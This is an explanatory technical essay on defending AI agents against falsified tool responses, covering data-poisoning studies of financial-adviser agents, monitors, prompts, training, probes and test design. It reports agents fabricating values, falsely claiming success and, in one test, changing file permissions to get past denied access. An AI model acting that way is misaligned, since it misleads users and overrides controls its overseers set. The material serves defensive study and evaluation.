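Detecting false data helps only if it changes what the agent does. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as financial advisers. The researchers replayed real conversations with ten investors, each with 23 requests for recommendations, once with correct data and once with falsified data. In the falsified data, they reversed the stocks' risk ratings, so that Tesla appeared among the safest. They also changed the volatility and return figures to match, and added misleading headlines.

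The main text reports that no agent questioned the data in any of the 1,563 turns where it was falsified. The appendix, however, reports about five turns in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the ratings looked reversed but accepted them because of the false volatility figures. More often, the model explained the conflict away. In 79 percent of the turns where it cited Tesla's false rating of 1, it called this the "highest risk", although 1 was the lowest rating on the scale.

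With falsified data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the investor in 92.6 percent of turns. The rate was already 78.3 percent with correct data, partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from and a single unsuitable one counted as a failure. A team that monitored only a standard measure of recommendation quality would have missed the problem. That measure fell only from 0.744 to 0.723, because it grades each stock the same way for every investor.

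Even when the researchers moved each risk rating by at most one level on the five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made unsuitable recommendations in 93.9 percent of turns, and monitors that looked for larger changes detected nothing. The evidence that false headlines alone can mislead an agent is weaker, because they raised the rate of unsuitable recommendations only from 78.3 to 78.7 percent. The headlines changed the recommendations by 0.176 on the study's scale, but repeating a session with correct data changed them by 0.174 to 0.230 in the models that, like Claude, ran on a provider's servers.

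*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study, tested whether detecting the false data would help. With one leading model, checking the data against what the model had learned in training flagged the false data in 99 to 100 percent of turns, but the model's recommendations were no more suitable overall. Asking a model to verify its own work also failed, because it read the same false data again.

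Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of the falsification inside one model, Gemma 3 12B, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features. Reversing the risk ratings changed this activity differently from shuffling the data at random. The two versions contained different numbers, so this difference doesn't show that the model represented one of them as false. One abstract of *Sell Me This Stock* therefore goes too far when it describes the result as the model detecting the manipulation.

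The cross-check is better evidence that noticing false data and acting on that knowledge are separate problems. The agents had instructions to base their recommendations on the tools and had no second source of data, which may explain why a warning changed so little. But better choices were available. In one example, GPT-5.2 recommended three low-risk stocks to a cautious investor despite their false ratings. If a check finds that data is probably false, the software should withhold the data or block actions that depend on it, instead of just warning the model.

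### How many liars a group can tolerate

An agent might protect itself against a false tool response by consulting more tools. A classical result in distributed systems sets a limit for a related problem, in which some members of a group may send false or contradictory messages (Byzantine faults). Without signatures, a group with *f* such members can be sure of reaching agreement only if it has more than 3*f* members in total, so it needs at least four to tolerate one such member.

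Suppose server A decides whether to move the shop and tells servers B and C. B receives "move" from A, but C claims that A told it "stay". Either C is lying or A sent two different orders, and B can't tell which because it sees the same messages in both cases. With a fourth server, B gets another report of A's order and can go with the majority. If the orders are digitally signed, the fourth server isn't needed, because C can't forge an order from A.

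The limit applies to a group whose members must all reach the same decision. The on-call agent decides alone, so it can't use the limit to work out how many tools to consult. If three tools measure the same thing and no more than one response is falsified, the agent can trust the answer that at least two of them give.

The agent's harder problem is that it doesn't know how many of its tools might be returning falsified responses. An attacker who controls the network link to four tools can falsify all four responses, much as a shared fault can accidentally make several readings wrong. Builders should therefore count the separate systems an attacker would have to control rather than the tools the agent can call.

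Search results are especially vulnerable to falsification because one party can publish many pages or influence which pages the agent sees. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, 2026) notes that safety tests almost always examine the model or the user's prompt, and never the system that ranks what the agent reads.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the lie

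The most useful second source is one the attacker can't reach. For the shop, this might be a test purchase made from outside the company's network. For the financial adviser, the software could check each recommended stock against a risk rating that the firm stores separately, and block any that are too risky for the investor.

Signatures can protect a response on its way to the agent. Each replica could sign its health report, including the time and a random number that the agent's software sent with the query. Nobody between the replica and the agent could then change the report or substitute an old one without the software noticing. But a signature proves who sent a report without proving that the report is true. An attacker who controls a replica can sign a false report, and someone who writes a misleading web page can sign the page. An attacker can also block a signed report, leaving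 the agent with missing data.

A builder can also limit what any single response can trigger. The tianpan.co blog post *Tool Outputs Are an Untrusted Channel Your Agent Treats as Trusted* (2026) describes a software security method called taint tracking. The software labels data from untrusted sources and anything computed from it, and refuses to use labelled data in sensitive operations until a separate check clears it. A language model reads everything as one text and doesn't keep such labels, so the software around it has to enforce the rule.

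At the shop, the software could let the agent run further checks or move 5 percent of customers to the backup site based on the metrics tool's report alone, but require confirmation from the load balancer before the agent moves everyone. This would limit the damage even if the agent fully believed a false report. But an attacker could block the load balancer's response during a real outage to stop the agent from moving all the customers, so the software should wake an engineer if no response arrives.

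## Improving an agent's judgement and testing it

Most of the defences described so far are in the software around the model. A builder can also try to improve the model's own judgement by changing its instructions, its training or its internal activity.

### Instructions to check

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions, including the two mentioned earlier, to the prompts of six models:

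- **Compare:** find the claim the answer depends on, and compare the tool response with prior knowledge and the limits of the task.
- **Verify:** if the response conflicts with these, make one follow-up check that looks for independent evidence against it. The check must differ in substance from the original call.
- **Disclose:** if the evidence conflicts, give the user the competing claims and the basis for each.

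Each cell below gives the change in the adoption rate for false content, then the change in accuracy when the tool was correct, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 / −3.3 | −9.8 / −4.5 | −9.0 / +0.2 |
| Verify | −4.0 / −0.1 | −4.0 / +1.8 | −9.8 / +0.1 |
| Disclose | −2.9 / −0.9 | −1.0 / −1.8 | −1.6 / +0.1 |

The reductions for search are smaller than the raw adoption rates suggest, because they cover only questions on which the agent received false content both with and without the instruction. For GPT-5.4 mini, the raw rate fell from 72.0 to 56.1 percent under "compare", but on the 316 questions that met this condition, it fell only from 70.2 to 67.1 percent. With the instruction, the model also received false content on 85 other questions, probably ones it would normally have answered without a search. It adopted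 the falsehood on only 13 of these, which lowered the raw rate.

Nearly all of the accuracy loss under "compare" in web search came from one model, Qwen3-30B. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent, while that of the other five models changed by less than a point. In the runs with false results, Qwen3-30B received the planted content on 204 questions, compared with about 378 in an ordinary run, apparently because it often answered from memory instead of searching. The average loss therefore probably came less from agents doubting correct results than from one model often not fetching them.

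"Verify" is the best of the three on this evidence, since it lowered adoption for every tool with almost no downside. "Disclose" is hard to judge by adoption, because an agent that presents both claims and then picks the false one still counts as adopting it.

Kraishan tried a simpler instruction on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, telling them after every tool call to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected". This made no detectable difference to the share of corrupted values that the agents treated as a problem, which went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent, or to the rate of false alarms.

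This result is compatible with the gains in the table, because Kraishan measured whether models noticed a conflict, while Yang and colleagues measured whether they adopted the false value. Models often notice a conflict and still pass on the false value, so an instruction that tells the agent what to do about conflicts can help even if the agent notices no more of them. Kraishan's instruction gave the agent nothing to compare the result with and no next step. The effects also vary a lot between models. "Compare" changed search adoption by less than half a point in two of the six models, so a test on one model family could easily find no effect.

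The type of task may also matter. Kraishan notes that a short disclaimer did improve detection in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, but those models were judging a single output on request rather than carrying out a longer plan.

Kaynar and colleagues tested an honesty prompt, a short clause telling agents to report when data was unavailable and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent of runs, and correct answers barely changed (45.6 to 44.9 percent). The benefit was largest when the failure was visible to the agent. Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent when the system denied permission, but rose from 38 to 40 percent when the tool returned a partial response. An agent that adds up half a table without detecting the missing rows has no sign that its total is fabricated, so the prompt doesn't stop it.

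A stronger warning can also leave much of the problem unsolved. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, gave a model photographs of objects that were certainly present, along with a detection tool's report. The model's average probability of saying that it could see the object was 0.99 after a correct report and 0.14 after a false report that the object was absent. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the probability after a false report to 0.46 and left the probability after a correct one almost unchanged. The test can't show the full harm of distrusting tools, because it had no cases in which the tool was right and the model had misread the picture.

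### Labels on the results

A tool's provider can attach a reliability label to each result. Yang and colleagues added such labels to falsified search results and told six models to take them into account. With no label, the models adopted 75.4 percent of the false answers. A "low" label reduced this to 70.3 percent, and a "high" label to 74.9 percent. Numbers worked less well than words, and the models still adopted 71.5 percent at a stated reliability of 0.10.

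Naming a source had little effect, and trust did not clearly increase with how well known the source was. Adoption was 72.4 percent for results labelled Wikipedia and 71.1 percent for those labelled X. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a statistically reliable effect.

The experiment put labels only on false results, so it doesn't show how many correct results a "low" label would lead agents to reject. An agent also needs a source for the label. The on-call agent could use the record of checked responses, but a five-point improvement is too small to protect the shop.

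### Training on bad responses

Yang and colleagues also trained three models further on search questions. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example runs, they used 194 successful runs with correct search results. In a second version, they added 64 runs in which a model had resisted false results. For direct preference optimization, they used 327 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same false result, and trained the model to prefer the reply that resisted it. In group relative policy optimization, the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded for correct ones.

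The cells again give the change in adoption, then the change in accuracy with correct results.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Imitation, with resisted falsehoods | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference pairs | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

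Only the preference pairs lowered adoption in all three models, and chance could easily explain the reduction in every model except Qwen3-30B. Imitation harmed GPT-OSS-20B most. The example runs all came from a Qwen model, which may be why the other two models learned poorly from them.

Distillation, in which a model learns to match the word probabilities of a teacher model, did even worse on Gemma 4 12B. Accuracy when the tool results were correct fell from 93.1 percent to between 58.6 and 73.0 percent, and adoption rose slightly. Most methods used only a few hundred training examples, so larger training sets might still work.

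Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, had far more success with a different kind of fault. They took recorded tool runs, cut each one off at a failure such as a timeout or an API error, and had GPT-5 write a good recovery from that point. They then trained four models on more than 50,000 of these runs. While an agent is working, PALADIN also matches each error it detects to the most similar of at least 55 stored examples and applies that example's remedy, such as retrying or switching tools.

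| Model | Failures recovered, untrained | Trained, without the stored examples | Trained, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone added 27 to 38 points, and the stored examples added another 15 to 31. For Gemma, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success fell from 71 percent to about 17 percent.

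There are reasons to discount these figures. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recoveries the models learned from and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to recover in the way GPT-5 prefers. The recovery rates that Vuddanti and colleagues cite for unfamiliar failures are also identical to those in the main test, so it is unclear how well the training carries over to such failures.

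PALADIN's remedies start after the system has detected an error. Such training could teach the on-call agent what to do when the metrics query times out. But a false "0 of 12" would not match any stored error, and the small gains with falsified search results suggest that learning to doubt a plausible response is harder.

### What the model registers internally

A language model's internal activity may differ between correct and corrupted tool results even when the model accepts both. Yang and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity in three models just after the code runner returned its first result, and kept only runs in which the model went on to accept the number. The probes separated correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 to 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

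The probe could be detecting something simpler than whether the models knew the results were false. The researchers corrupted a result by multiplying it by an arbitrary factor, and reversed its sign half the time. The sum of two numbers with three decimal places has at most three, but a corrupted sum can have many more. A probe could learn to detect numbers that look odd for the problem, even if the model hasn't worked out the right value. A builder with access to a model's internals might still use a probe as an alarm, if it also works on faults it has not seen. A probe trained on multiplied numbers may not recognise a stale replica count.

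Steering uses the same internal difference to change behaviour. The researchers took the average difference in activity between corrupted and correct results and added it to the model's activity while it wrote its answer. For Qwen3-30B on 100 new problems, the strength mattered a great deal:

| Strength | False results adopted | Correct answers, tool wrong | Correct answers, tool right |
|---|---|---|---|
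| None | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

At full strength, the model adopted almost no false results because it could hardly answer. At a strength of 0.25, steering helped Qwen3-30B, but it lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy when given false results from 17 to 7 percent. Steering Gemma in the opposite direction raised that accuracy to as much as 36 percent, while adoption stayed about the same. The direction apparently doesn't represent "this tool is wrong" in the same way in each model. A lower adoption rate therefore doesn't by itself show that steering, or any other change, has made the agent more accurate.

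### A monitor for the agent's answers

Kaynar and colleagues left the agent unchanged and added a Monitor, which uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise it. Once an error has appeared, the Monitor reviews every step and can send the agent up to five directives, for instance to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. It then checks the final answer in four stages:

- **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool response.
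- **Surface.** If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
- **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it again from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before grounding can reject an answer, because a correct total need not appear in any response.
- **Drift.** A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

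A rejected answer goes back to the agent with advice, and the agent can revise it once. An early version instead asked a language model directly whether each answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so it was nearly useless as a filter.

With the full Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Without the drift check, 54.7 percent of runs were correct and 13.4 percent contained fabrications. The two Llama agents improved most, with the smaller one rising from 19 to 39 percent correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, perhaps partly because the recomputation stage misread some tasks and rejected good answers. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's advice, since the Monitor made 6.4 calls per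 run on average.

The Monitor helped little with partial responses. Fabrication fell from 38.3 to 32.1 percent with the full Monitor, but was 40.7 percent when the Monitor ran without the drift check. In the truncated sales table example, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000. The step-by-step review never started because no error had appeared, as happened in 224 of the 324 runs with partial responses. Recomputing the sum from the same rows also gives $32,000, so the Monitor finds no mismatch between the answer and the tool response, even though the table is incomplete and the total is wrong.

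It would also pass a false "0 of 12", because that number is in the metrics tool's response. Catching these cases requires evidence from outside the response, such as a separate row count or data from the load balancer.

Liu and colleagues tried to keep unhelpful responses from reaching the agent by screening tool calls before they ran. Their agents answered questions about images with tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. Among 15,782 calls, 11.8 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9 percent did the reverse. A small classifier, ToolGate, used the conversation and the proposed call to determine whether the call should run. It cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question in one model and reduced the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) to between 64 and 69 percent of the original in two models, with about the same average accuracy.

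ToolGate makes its decision before the tool responds, so it can't tell a good response from a bad one. It suits agents that can often answer without the tool. The on-call agent can't, because the metrics query is its only source of information about the replicas.

### Building the test

A builder who wants to know whether any of these measures helps needs a test in which the true state of the world is known. For the on-call agent, this could be a small copy of the shop in which the builder sets the replicas' condition and the metrics tool's response separately:

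| True state | Metrics tool's response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 running | 12 of 12 | Clean run |
| 12 running | Timeout | Loud fault |
| 12 running | 0 of 12 | Quiet fault |
| 12 running | 0 of 12, measured 40 minutes earlier | Stale reading |
| All down | 0 of 12 | Real anomaly |
| All down | 12 of 12, measured before the outage | Stale reading that hides an outage |

The quiet fault and the real anomaly begin with the same response, so an agent that always believes the tool or always doubts it will fail one of them. Something else in the environment has to differ, or no agent could tell the two cases apart. For example, if the load balancer shows failed requests only when the replicas are really down, a careful agent can get both right.

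To test how an agent handles stale readings, the builder can record a real response and replay it later, keeping the original measurement time in some runs and removing it in others. The plausible falsehoods in Yang and colleagues' search test include values that used to be correct.

Most test runs should be clean, or the agent may learn from the test to expect faults. The builder should also record whether each fault reached the agent, because an agent that never calls the metrics tool hasn't shown that it can resist a false reading from it. A new prompt can also change which questions expose an agent to false content, as happened with GPT-5.4 mini.

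A test's restrictions can decide its result. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that block on 24 tasks where the system denied access, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while the smaller Llama reached only 4.2 percent. The test's builder has to decide beforehand whether changing permissions counts as a success, because a denied permission in a company's live system may be deliberate.

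### How many runs

Agents vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 84.4 percent of the time for one model and 41.7 percent for three others. Overall, fault-free runs matched one another 63.3 percent of the time, and runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6 percent of the time. The difference is under 4 points, whereas comparing the timeout runs with a perfect score would suggest a loss of 40. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9 percent.

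Repeating the same task usually adds less information than running a new one. Kraishan's rate of 58.8 percent for noticing corrupted values comes from 374 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate would plausibly lie between about 54 and 64 percent. But they cover only 24 tasks, and some faults are easier to spot than others, so the published range is wider, at 46 to 71 percent. A builder with time for 400 runs will usually learn more from 100 tasks run four times each than from 20 tasks run 20 times each.

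### Four separate scores

| Score | What it counts | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Bad responses that the agent treats as a problem | Correct responses that it treats as a problem |
| Adoption | False content in the final answer or in an action | Adoption when the agent can answer without the tool |
| Disclosure | Answers that tell the user about the conflict | Warnings after correct responses |
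| Recovery | Runs that reach the true answer or the right final state | Clean runs of the same task |

Code can score adoption and recovery by comparing numbers or system states with the known truth. When the answer is free text, a language model may have to judge it, and the question it is given affects how consistent its judgements are. Kaynar and colleagues first asked two models to sort 216 runs by behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or repeating calls, and the two agreed on 67 percent. The models agreed on 94 percent when asked instead to compare each run's final answer with the truth and classify it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

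Noticing is harder to score because the score depends on how the agent words its reply. Kraishan tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, but the grading model and a human reader often disagreed. They agreed on 85.9 percent of 92 trials when the question was yes-or-no.

Tests should also score false and true readings separately, because the importance of each score depends on how common that kind of reading is, and a single accuracy score would hide the difference. Suppose agent A acts on 30 percent of false reports of an outage and dismisses 5 percent of true ones, while agent B acts on 10 percent of the false ones and dismisses 30 percent of the true ones. Using the earlier losses of 50 for a needless move and 200 for a missed outage, they do about equally well on an ordinary night, when 16 percent of such reports are true, with an average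 loss of 14.2 for A and 13.8 for B. After the risky change, when 98 percent are true, the average loss is 10 for A and 59 for B.

### Telling suspicion from detection

An agent can raise its rate of noticing faults just by complaining more. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Its measure of that ability is

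*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of bad responses that the agent treats as a problem and *F* is the share of correct ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. An agent that can't tell the two apart has a *d′* of 0.

In Kraishan's data, *F* is 26.8 percent. *H* is 58.8 percent for quiet faults and 91.3 percent for loud ones, which gives

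- quiet faults: *d′* = 0.22 − (−0.62) = 0.84
- loud faults: *d′* = 1.36 − (−0.62) = 1.98.

Whether an alarm is worth following also depends on how common faults are. Suppose 2 percent of a tool's responses are quietly wrong. Out of 10,000 responses, the agent flags about 118 of the 200 wrong ones and about 2,626 of the 9,800 correct ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms are right. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 58.8 ÷ 26.8, or about 2.2, which is very weak evidence.

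Making the agent less suspicious doesn't solve this. If its *d′* stays at 0.84, fewer false alarms come at the price of many more missed faults:

| Correct responses flagged | Quiet faults flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 26.8% | 58.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% | 8% |
| 1% | 7% | 12% |

A better *d′* requires better evidence. The learned rules that Panthi and Abdelfattah tested on ToolMaze flagged 79.6 percent of quiet faults and 1.39 percent of correct responses, which gives a *d′* of about 3.0. At the same fault rate of 2 percent, 54 percent of their notes would be right. The tasks and faults were different, so the comparison is rough.

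These calculations use Kraishan's rates for something they were not designed to measure. The 26.8 percent may include complaints about the task as well as doubts about the response. The true rate of false alarms about tools could therefore be much lower, which would make alarms more useful.

The rates themselves are also uncertain. Across both published ranges, *d′* for quiet faults could be from 0.2 to 1.5, although the extremes are unlikely. The *d′* estimate also pools six models that differ in how readily they report problems, and it assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. That assumption fits poorly with loud faults, where the agent mostly reads an error message.

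Clean runs contain few surprising readings, so *F* is a poor measure of how often an agent would dismiss a real outage. A builder should calculate a second *F* from the real anomalies in the test. An agent that flags 5 percent of ordinary responses but 60 percent of true reports of "0 of 12" would have an excellent first *F*, even though it would be dangerous to put on call.

### Stated confidence

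The on-call agent could also give its confidence as a number. If it put the probability of an outage at 16 percent, software could compare that with the 20 percent threshold for moving the shop. This works only if outages happen about as often as the agent estimates.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was in its wrong answers. On factual questions from HotpotQA, its average confidence when wrong was 86 percent without a tool, 91 percent with web search and 97 percent after training in how to search. On maths problems from MATH-500, where the tool was a code runner, it fell from 97 to 91 to 89 percent across the equivalent conditions. The comparison used only questions that the model got wrong under all three conditions, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the changes.

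The researchers credit the code runner's exact feedback, and they group database queries with it because those also give exact feedback. But exact feedback helps only if the tool works, and a broken metrics query can return the same false zero every time. A model with 89 percent confidence in its wrong answers is also still badly overconfident.

Researchers commonly use three measures of confidence. Expected calibration error puts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three agents each judge ten readings and get six right:

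| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% when right, 20% when wrong | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1 |

The agent that always says 60 percent has no calibration error, but its number can't show which readings to check. The third agent is by far the most useful, yet it has a higher calibration error. This is a practical risk. *SMARTCAL* (2024) describes models that gave the same score, such as 80 percent, whenever they used the search tool. It also notes that calibration error can look perfect by accident. If the test records a missing score as zero and the model gets nearly everything wrong, zero confidence matches near-zero accuracy.

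*The Confidence Dichotomy* also tried to train better confidence into models that use search. An earlier reward gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted its Brier score. The trouble is that a correct answer given with no confidence then earns 0, the same as a wrong answer given with no confidence, so the model may have too little reason to get the answer right. The new reward keeps the two apart. For a stated confidence *q*, it is

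1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a correct answer

−*β*₂*q*² for a wrong one.

A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the model's true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is highest at

*q* = *pβ*₁ / (*pβ*₁ + (1 − *p*)*β*₂).

When *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal, this is *p*, so the model does best by stating its real chance. A larger *β*₁ would reward overconfidence, and a larger *β*₂ caution.

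The training cut calibration error by up to 68 percent and raised AUROC by up to 17 percent, with accuracy close to that of models rewarded only for correct answers. The benefits also carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and they were given ordinary search results with no planted falsehoods. An agent that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be well calibrated on quiet faults or real anomalies, so a builder should ask for its confidence in every run of the fault test and calculate these measures separately for each.
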